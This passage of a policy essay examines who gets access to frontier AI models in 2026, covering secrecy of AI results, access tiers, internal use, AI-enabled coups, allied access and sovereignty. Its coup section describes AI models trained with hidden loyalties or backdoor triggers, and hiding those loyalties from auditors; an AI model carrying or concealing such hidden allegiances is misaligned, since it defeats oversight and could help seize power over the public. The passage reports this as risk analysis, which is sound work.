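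AI could take over the first look at each manuscript, but in the medium case that would save only a fifth of the hours. It would save much more if it could also do the close study. However, a model that fails to recognise one kind of problem would miss it in every manuscript.

Keeping results secret would be easier for a government that already knew which ones worried it. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders cannot tell what else the model solved. If officials had persuaded the company to hold back two or three manuscripts, their absence would not have left the kind of gap that Flerov noticed. An independent panel of mathematicians has urged AI companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing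 they used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If companies followed this advice fully, such omissions would be harder to hide.

### What secrecy gains and what it costs

Secrecy gives a state an advantage only until a rival finds the same result, but it slows the state's own scientists from the start. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders. Most ended in 1945, so an invention from 1940 could remain secret for about five years and one from 1945 for only months. The economist Daniel Gross found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues later estimated that five years of secrecy reduced citations by about 45%. Citations are an imperfect measure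 of how much other inventors learned, but both studies suggest that inventors learn less from an invention the longer it stays secret.

The United States would gain little by hiding a proof that requires only a strong model and a well-known question. Its head start would be at most about 6.5 months, the Institute for Progress's estimate of the US lead over China, and other American companies could publish the proof sooner. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, and days before OpenAI's release Meta said that its model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

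Code-breaking is the main exception, because a new attack on a widely used cipher could be extremely valuable to an intelligence agency even if it stayed secret for only six months. Keeping it secret would also leave the agency's own country at risk, as keeping a software flaw secret does. Such research is becoming affordable. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic spent $100,000 on a search that found cryptographic weaknesses, a sum that many governments and some criminals could afford. Replacing a cipher takes longer than repairing a program, so publishing an attack immediately could do harm. It would usually be better to warn the maintainers of affected systems and publish after a delay.

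How long a result might stay secret depends on what a rival would need to discover it independently. The periods in the table are rough judgments.

| Result | What a rival would need | How long secrecy might last |
|---|---|---|
| A proof from a single prompt | A similar model and the same question | Months |
| The product of a very large computation | Millions of dollars of computing at first | One or two years |
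| A finding from rare data | The same data or a good substitute | As long as the data stays secret |
| A design that needs physical tests | Laboratories, test sites and time | Years, unless the product reveals it |

Nearly all the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's earlier claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, took a swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That cost would not deter rivals for long. If the price of such work fell five- to tenfold a year, as the price of reaching a given AI test score has, a $5 million computation would cost between $50,000 and $200,000 two years later.

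A state can protect its lead for longer if that lead depends on rare data. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and China carried out 45. A Chinese model could not calculate all the measurements from the American tests, and China could not repeat the tests without breaking its own moratorium. Even a country with an excellent model needs time for physical testing, though it can often learn from a rival's finished product by buying it and taking it apart.

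Keeping nuclear weapons research secret also does relatively little harm, since few people outside the government could lawfully build on it. The Genesis Mission's work on weapons components is therefore a good candidate for secrecy. The companies that are supposed to build commercial fusion reactors need the results of the mission's fusion research, so that work is a poor candidate even where it uses data that rivals lack.

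## Who inside a country would get access to the strongest systems?

In 2026, AI companies chose most of the users of their strongest models. But the US government objected to some of their plans, wanted more access for itself and, for a few weeks in June, approved customers. One bank could have a model that its competitor could not buy, and the developer's own staff had it before either bank.

Users fall into five access tiers, listed here roughly in the order in which they get a new model.

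| Access tier | What its members can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Unreleased models, sometimes with few safeguards | GPT-4 for six months before its release |
| Government agencies | Restricted models, by agreement with the company | Claude Mythos Preview at the National Security Agency |
| Vetted firms | Restricted models, for approved purposes | Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Cyber |
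| Paying customers | The strongest released models, with full safeguards | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| The public | Free services and open-weight models | The free version of ChatGPT |

The order in which institutions get access can vary. The Trump administration was still seeking wider access to Mythos Preview ten days after Anthropic named JPMorgan as one of the model's first users, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

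Two tiers of users may also get the same model with only the safeguards differing, as buyers of Fable and vetted users of Mythos do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so ordinary customers lose very little there. Anthropic published only the Mythos scores for cybersecurity and protein design, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce performance in the areas where they matter most.

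### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not put the model on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The launch partners were the Linux Foundation and ten companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use. On the day of the announcement, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five large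 banks on the model, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation.

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos, but in late April the White House opposed its plan to add about 70 to the first 50 or so. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. The fear of misuse had some basis, because members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic replied to the concern about computing power that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

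About five weeks later Anthropic added some 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many as it had planned in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the expansion followed several weeks of close work with its partners and the US government. The government's objection seems to have delayed the expansion but not reduced it, though neither side has said what changed.

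The June announcement also gave the clearest criteria for admission. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the software of most new members could affect more than 100 million people, and every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria favour big suppliers over their customers. A hospital with its own ageing software would not qualify, however exposed it was, but it would benefit if its suppliers fixed the software it buys from them.

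Access has widened since then. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, and in August it let business customers use Mythos 5 inside a tool that scans their code, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Since October any security team has been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The price per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) has fallen from $25 for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2, and the main obstacle for most firms is now the vetting.

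### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began in April as Trusted Access for Cyber, and its first members were security researchers, software security groups and large companies (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*). It is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. According to OpenAI, approved users at the end of November got models that refused fewer requests, by an amount that depended on the user's tier and the model.

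| Model | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Any adult can apply for Blue, but only organisations can normally get Red. Governments have their own application form. OpenAI considers who the applicants are, what they intend to do, how risky that would be and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a subscription does not guarantee admission, and members may not pass their access on to customers. Security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's models into their own products through a separate partner scheme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals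 new cyber model*.

These criteria are reasonable, but they leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. It can turn away a firm that competes with one of its partners, and the published rules include no way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

### Pressure from those left out

Firms began asking for Anthropic's Mythos almost immediately. Two weeks after the launch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had confirmed they had it, and a source said Citigroup did too. Banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage, and a source expected the matter to reach the Treasury (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*). Senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European bank that had the model. Deutsche Bank's chief executive said everyone was trying to get it, but he thought it right to limit access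 for now.

In India, the payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 pressed Anthropic for early access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). In Washington, technology companies and trade groups joined White House meetings on the government's AI policy, Axios reports. Officials also drafted guidance that would let agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

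Firms wanted access and asked for it, but this evidence doesn't show that lobbying decided who got it. No public record explains why Anthropic admitted one bank before another. The excluded banks had a security reason to complain, since attackers might turn to their systems while competitors with access repaired their own. Unlike a private decision, a published test such as Anthropic's 100 million people gives officials and competitors something to check.

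### Why company staff matter most

A company's own staff get a new model first, and outsiders know least about how they use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study by the testing organisation Apollo Research, collects the few known cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and had Voice Engine, which imitates voices, for more than a year. Some researchers use "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request because the company has not trained them to refuse.

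Internal use matters more as models become able to do AI research, because whoever has the best model can use it to build the next one. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company whose methods normally become three times as efficient each year. If an internal model raised this to nine times, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one. If the company kept the model in-house for those six months, its staff would be a year of normal progress ahead of the public.

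The company may give such a model to all its staff, to a few teams or only to its leaders. A smaller group is less likely to leak the model, but it includes fewer people who could notice and report misuse. The study recommends written rules on who may use internal models and for what, a board to supervise them, and tests for models that secretly pursue goals of their own. It also recommends that companies tell the government what their internal models can do and plan with it for emergencies. The internal teams and auditors promised in the September accord would meet some of these recommendations if they look at unreleased models.

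Stix and colleagues acknowledge that very little is publicly known about internal use. The known cases they cite show companies delaying releases, sometimes for good safety reasons, but none shows anyone abusing a head start. The argument for supervision rests on how valuable a head start could become.

### A leader's reasons to share or withhold

Whether a government wants its citizens to have strong AI depends partly on whose support its leader needs. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003) sets out selectorate theory, in which a leader stays in power by keeping a winning coalition satisfied. The leader can give coalition members private rewards, such as contracts and jobs, or pay for public goods that benefit everybody, such as roads and honest courts. The book is not about AI, and the application that follows is an illustration, not a published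 result.

If a leader has resources R and spends P on public goods, each of the W members of the coalition can receive (R − P) ÷ W. With R = 100 and P = 0, each member gets 20 in a coalition of five and 0.1 in a coalition of a thousand. The leader could instead spend 50 on a public good worth 1 to every person in the country.

| Supporters (W) | What each gets if P = 0 | What each gets if P = 50 |
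|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 |

A leader's supporters would prefer private rewards if there were five of them and a public good if there were a thousand. Exclusive access to a frontier model is a private reward, because a bank or a security service gains most from it when others go without. General access resembles a public good, because it makes the whole economy more productive. A leader who depends on a few generals and businessmen therefore has reason to reserve the best model for them, while one who needs millions of votes has reason to let companies sell it.

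However, AI does not divide up like money, because a company that has trained a model can serve a thousand users for little more than the cost of the computing. If a private company pays for general access itself and owes tax on the profits, P is close to zero, and even a leader with few supporters might allow it. China's leaders don't depend on competitive elections, yet they promote the use of AI across the economy and restrict what public models may say rather than who may use them.

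The formula also doesn't account for the danger that supporters might use a strong model against the leader, or for company ownership of the model in most countries. The theory is disputed too. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reported in 2008 that most of the book's statistical findings about coalition size disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy.

A more important omission for AI is that the formula treats W as fixed. A leader needs supporters because somebody has to collect taxes, run offices and carry weapons. If machines could do that work, the leader would need fewer supporters.

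### Would states still need their citizens?

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument about whole populations. Modern states educate people and keep them healthy partly because workers produce the wealth that governments tax. If AI did most work more cheaply, a state could live on the revenue from data centres and would have less reason to invest in its people. Citizens would also lose the power to strike or withhold taxes. Drago and Laine compare this with oil states, whose rulers can live on oil revenue. They want developers to build AI that makes individual workers more capable instead of replacing them.

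Research on oil states partly supports the comparison. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even allowing for differences in income. He suggested that their rulers used the money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. They argued that the oil states in Ross's comparison may have been undemocratic for other reasons.

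Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and started keeping the profits. If they are right, AI would harm democracy most where the state or the ruling family collects AI profits directly, as in the Gulf. Norway shows that state collection of oil profits need not harm democracy, though it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

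The analogy also depends on AI replacing most workers, which has not happened. In 2024, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls supplied about five-sixths of US federal revenue. A government that relies this heavily on taxing workers would ruin its finances by neglecting them. If AI did replace most workers, citizens of a democracy would still have their votes. The intelligence curse is a warning that those votes might become easier to take away, because nobody would need the cooperation of the people who lost them.

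### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how somebody might use AI to seize power. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers and officials to obey. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few were in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI much stronger than today's could remove this protection in three ways.

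The first is open loyalty to one leader. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the military might rush them into service during a crisis before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order.

The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its models build a hidden allegiance into their successors, which the armed forces might eventually use. Researchers have already trained models with hidden aims that affect their behaviour only after a chosen signal, though doing this unnoticed in a major product would be very hard today.

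The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials could keep for themselves a model that surpassed everyone else in hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They might then take control of other people's military machines or outmanoeuvre every opponent.

The routes can combine. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best model could use it to hide secret loyalties from auditors with weaker models. In selectorate theory's terms, all three routes shrink the winning coalition towards one person.

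"AI-Enabled Coups" proposes countering open loyalty by making models follow the law and ensuring that no single person commands enough military AI to stage a coup. To counter secret loyalty, it proposes that independent auditors see the models' training data and inner workings, and that armies buy from several developers. To counter exclusive access, it recommends giving the public access to general reasoning and planning abilities where possible, and otherwise giving access to many people in the company, its auditors, the executive and the legislature. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but suggests that even removable ones could prevent some attempts, because many of the people who might seize power would act only if an easy opportunity appeared.

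The rule on illegal orders is the hardest of these to write. In a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about the law, a military robot would have to decide which of them to obey. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an early version of this problem. Obeying the chain of command is sound while the orders are lawful, but refusals to obey have often stopped coups, and machines that followed every order would remove that check. Allowing machines to refuse would give some power to whoever trained them.

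### A state that is too strong or too weak

Restricting access can make a government too powerful, while widening it can make the government too weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. Outside that corridor, the state is either despotic, able to watch and control everyone, or absent, unable to enforce its laws against companies, criminals or other groups with better AI.

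They expect AI to act through three channels. It could replace officials who now use their judgment in individual cases, turn government departments into automated systems, and change how citizens make their wishes known. To keep a society in the corridor, they recommend human supervision of automated decisions, privacy-protecting technology, and new ways for citizens to take part in government.

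Access to a strong model does not by itself make a state powerful, because its agencies must also be able to act on the results. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI system correctly identified fake companies set up for tax fraud, but the tax department was slow to act on the warnings because it had no procedure for doing so. Such delays give legislatures and courts some time to set limits, which they would lose if the government automated the follow-up as well.

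### What works against narrow access

Competition is the main reason to doubt that a few people will keep the best models to themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. A company that still withholds a model after its competitors have released similar ones loses customers, and others can get the same capabilities elsewhere. Competition would no longer offer this protection if one company got far ahead or if the government merged the leading projects.

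Companies also need the money from selling their models. Anthropic put its first model of this class on public sale only two months after the restricted launch (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Stix and colleagues predict that using the best models internally will eventually earn more than selling them. But companies have to pay for chips and data centres now, and as long as they depend on customers and investors to finance the next model, they have a strong reason to keep selling the current one.

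Elections and courts still work as checks, but they are slower. US voters have given Democrats control, from January, of the committees that can question AI executives, and Judge Lin ruled against much of the government's campaign against Anthropic six months after it began. Neither would help much in the fastest of Forethought's scenarios, in which a small group gains a decisive advantage within months and hides it. Checking such a group would require people with early access who can raise the alarm, and Congress was not among Glasswing's launch partners.

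There is also a good case for keeping some abilities from the public. Epoch AI compared results from about fifteen cyber tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a Mythos model did this for a Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute found Mythos substantially better at attacking computers than any model it had tested before. By June, Glasswing's members had used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, though a flaw remains exploitable until someone fixes it.

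Davidson and his co-authors accept this case. They want defenders to use strong cyber models to secure important systems before developers release those models widely, which is roughly what Glasswing did. They also fear a monopoly on hacking and weapons design, but they want general reasoning and planning abilities shared most widely. A company can withhold help with cyberattacks while selling access to the model's other abilities, as Anthropic does with Fable. This restriction is much easier to justify than withholding a whole model, provided that several independent groups can use the restricted abilities and that company staff, who can work without the safeguards, are also supervised.

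## Which other countries would get access, and on what terms?

No foreign government has a guaranteed right to use the strongest American models. In June 2026 the United States cut off its allies along with everyone else, and European agencies have since had to negotiate for access company by company. In another cut-off, suppliers could switch off online models within hours, but a country would keep any model weights it already held.

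### What a supplier can take back

| What the country receives | How fast the supplier can withdraw it | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Within hours | Work the model has already done |
| A data centre that foreign companies run | Days or weeks, if they withdraw staff and software | The building, its power supply and any chips it owns |
| Chips | New deliveries stop at once | Years of use from installed chips |
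| Model weights | Never, though updates can stop | A working copy |
| A share of the profits | At the next payment | The money already paid |

A threat to withdraw access works best when the loss would be immediate, substitutes are poor and the supplier would lose little by following through. Suppliers can cut off online access fastest, and the company that runs the model can also see what foreign users ask it. But every cut-off gives customers a reason to look for a substitute.

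Supplying chips gives slower leverage, mainly over the growth of a country's computing capacity. World capacity is growing so fast that if deliveries to a country stopped, its share of the total would fall by more than two-thirds in a year, even if all its existing chips kept working. A supplier that hands over a model's weights loses its leverage over that model and can only offer or withhold the next one. Sharing profits gives a supplier leverage only over a government that has come to rely on the money.

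### The GPS precedent

For years the US military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, while American forces got precise positions. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, but the United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the mere possibility of being denied GPS led US allies as well as rivals to build alternatives. China developed BeiDou, Europe funded Galileo and Russia restored its ageing GLONASS network, and together they spent tens of billions of dollars. Fear of denial was only part of the reason. The Soviet Union had launched the first GLONASS satellite in 1982, and European governments also wanted work for their space industry.

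The United States kept its leverage for more than 16 years after Clinton's decision, until Galileo began offering services in December 2016. It then permanently lost much of that leverage, because ordinary phones now use several satellite systems at once. An AI supplier may lose its leverage sooner, since a customer who is cut off can download a somewhat weaker model the same day. But the supplier can use its leverage more precisely, because it can refuse a single customer, whereas GPS satellites broadcast one civilian signal to everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski also think promises of continued access are less credible for AI, because the models belong to private firms with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

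### What the United States offers its partners

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of US companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department selects packages, which can then receive federal loans, guarantees and other support. The companies must still obey export controls, and the order does not guarantee buyers continued supply.

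In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that agree to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its early members included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India in February. Members say they will protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, but their declaration is not binding and does not entitle them to chips or models.

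Membership has given little protection so far. The June order cut off users in every member country outside the United States. The chip rule of November 2026 restricts shipments to Singapore and makes it harder for Israeli companies to have their own chips made. Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", and those without separate approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

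Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal with the United States would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for US companies. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and accepted limits on technology cooperation with China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's approval covered about a third of the yearly amount reported for it in May.

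The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to the Emirates unless every party to the sale is on a preapproved list. Washington can therefore adjust the country's supply one company at a time. The United States also depends to some extent on the Emirates for computing capacity and investment.

### How allies reacted to the June order

The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to allies and rivals alike. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea lost a tool they had been using to find flaws in energy, water, health and telephone systems. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said British companies had been testing the model and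 hospitals had been piloting it. It also reports a French presidential candidate's warning that a dependent nation can be disconnected overnight.

The European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Its spokesman added that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Most foreign customers could go back to an older, weaker Claude model.

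The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Évian three days after the order. President Macron argued that wider access was in the US's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Several delegations talked with the US commerce secretary about a "trusted partner" status that would let approved countries or companies use the restricted models for cyber defence. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The summit ended without an agreement on either idea.

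Governments then mostly went back to bargaining. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May, but the two sides argued for months over the type and scope of that access. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* notes that ENISA already had OpenAI's best models, including GPT-6 Astra, so it did not depend wholly on Anthropic.

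Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. British officials feared that similar exclusions would follow, according to a government source in ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). It is unclear how much of the decision was Anthropic's, because foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after the US government eased its restrictions.

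Some governments began looking for other suppliers. The French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies by 19 June, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). The day after the order, a Chinese competitor, Z.ai, released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. Japan's Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, treats these launches as responses to the order, but only their timing and advertising could have been, because training such a model takes longer than a day.

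### How far behind would an excluded country be?

A country without American models could still run open-weight ones. Epoch AI put these about four months behind the best closed models in May 2026. One way to express the gap is by the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, a country that is four months behind has models that handle tasks half as long. More generally, the excluded country's task length as a share of the leader's is

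share = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Basis | Share, if task length doubles every 4 months | Share, if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | Asia Society's figure for the US–China gap (2–3 months) | 65% | 78% |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, open-weight models in general | 50% | 67% |
| 6.5 months | Institute for Progress, US lead over China with distillation | 32% | 53% |
| 13 months | Institute for Progress, without distillation | 11% | 28% |

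The shortest lag comes from Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

When the best closed model can do a 16-hour job, an open-weight model four months behind can do an eight-hour one. A year later the figures would be 128 and 64 hours. A tax office that uses AI for two-hour jobs would lose little in either year by relying on the open-weight model. But a country defending its networks against an attacker with the better model could lose a great deal, and open-weight models are weakest at cyber work. The joint US-UK assessment of Kimi K3, as Woodward and Rogoyski report it, used a simulated company network with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary foreign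 customer would not get the full benefit of the better model.

The estimate of half assumes that the lag stays the same, which may depend on copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they do not show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. Fear of copying may also have contributed to the June order, according to a single-source report in Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent*. If the Institute for Progress is right, stopping this kind of copying, known as distillation, would set back every country that relies on Chinese open-weight models. The models available to them would handle tasks about a tenth as long as the leader's can, down from about a third.

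The lag could also shrink. AEI's *Beijing wants to lock down AI. Washington should open it up* says a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos in cybersecurity. That seems doubtful if the model was open-weight. Kimi K3, released a month later, beat every earlier open-weight model on a test of exploit development but still performed far worse than the closed models.

This also assumes that developers will keep publishing their weights. China already makes companies register models before offering them to the public, and Compliance Week argues that Beijing could extend these rules to weights that leave the country with few additions. Some US officials have considered restricting open-weight models too, but for now the White House has exempted Chinese ones from its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.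 If releases stopped, a country could keep the models it had downloaded, but its task length as a share of the leader's would halve every four months. A country that started at half the leader's task length would be at a sixteenth after a year.

The country also needs hardware. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 connected accelerators. At the American rental price of March 2026, 64 H100s would cost about $1.3 million a year, although the model may need newer, more expensive chips. Almost any government could afford that for a small group of officials, but a service for a whole economy would need thousands of chips, most of which are American. Developers also need chips, and in July a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If he is right, better enforcement would slow the next open model.

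### Build, pool, bargain or depend

After the June order, European researchers agreed that Europe was too dependent on American models but disagreed about what to do about it. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to build and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

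Woodward and Rogoyski agree with Röttger about the frontier. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and expect a single training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Britain's best-known public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A country with domestic data centres often still depends on the same supplier. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

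On one view, most countries can build the capacity to run models. Domestic infrastructure for sensitive government work would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars, and adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. This capacity would keep essential services running if access to foreign models were cut off, though with weaker models.

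Countries that pool their resources can afford a larger project. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", after the European aircraft maker that several countries built up together. The countries would still have to agree on who pays and whose work goes first, which Europe has found difficult with its gigafactories. They would also need imported chips.

Countries can bargain for access if they control something the leader needs, as the Netherlands does with ASML's lithography machines and Taiwan does with TSMC's factories. But a ban on new lithography machines would take months or years to reduce the supply of chips, while the United States can cut off access to a model in an afternoon. Refusing to service existing machines would do damage sooner, but it would also harm the country making the threat and all its other customers. Washington could also retaliate, because ASML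 makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Control over a critical supply is therefore more useful for negotiating a long-term agreement than for ending a sudden cut-off. Countries without such control can offer money, electricity or sites for data centres.

A country that accepts dependence on foreign suppliers can still limit the damage if it loses access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to seek contracts that require notice before a withdrawal. They also advise storing the weights of an open model on domestic hardware and regularly practising the switch to it. Two American suppliers would protect a customer from an order against one company, as OpenAI's models did for ENISA, but not from an order covering the whole American industry. A Chinese supplier would reduce that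 risk but add concerns about spying and political pressure.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) measures a country's dependence by dividing the computing power it controls by all the computing power it uses, and does the same for frontier models. A country that owns 10 units of computing power and rents 40 from abroad has a sovereignty of 0.2. If the foreign supplier cuts it off, its sovereignty rises to 1 while its computing power falls by 80%. The ratio is therefore a poor goal by itself, and the paper tracks total computing power separately. The model is qualitative and gives no estimates for real countries. In the model, building everything at home can also disappoint, because chips, electricity, water and skilled staff take different lengths of time to acquire, and the scarcest of them holds up the rest unless the country can import it.

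Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, objects to sovereignty as a goal. He distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which every input is domestic, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some inputs. He fears that states pursuing strong sovereignty will favour military projects at the expense of public uses such as health and education. Each state's precautions would then alarm the others and create the hostile world they were preparing for. He proposes agreements under which states share technology by default, have to justify withholding it, and get more advanced capabilities in return for more transparency.

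Frazier's objection applies strongly to dozens of countries each trying to build a frontier model, but only weakly to a modest data centre that keeps hospitals and tax offices running. He wrote more than a year before the June order, which damaged the trust his agreements need. A government cannot rely on sharing as the default if the supplier can suspend it by letter. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allied cyber defenders, and these would make such an agreement more credible. For most countries, the sensible course is to use the best foreign models, keep a tested domestic fallback and negotiate for those guarantees, alone or with others. Pooling enough resources to compete at the frontier is realistic only for a group as rich as the EU, and would take even the EU years.

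### Why a leading state might share

Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, use "benefit sharing" to mean deliberate efforts to widen international access to the gains from AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis classify these efforts by what the leading state or company shares.

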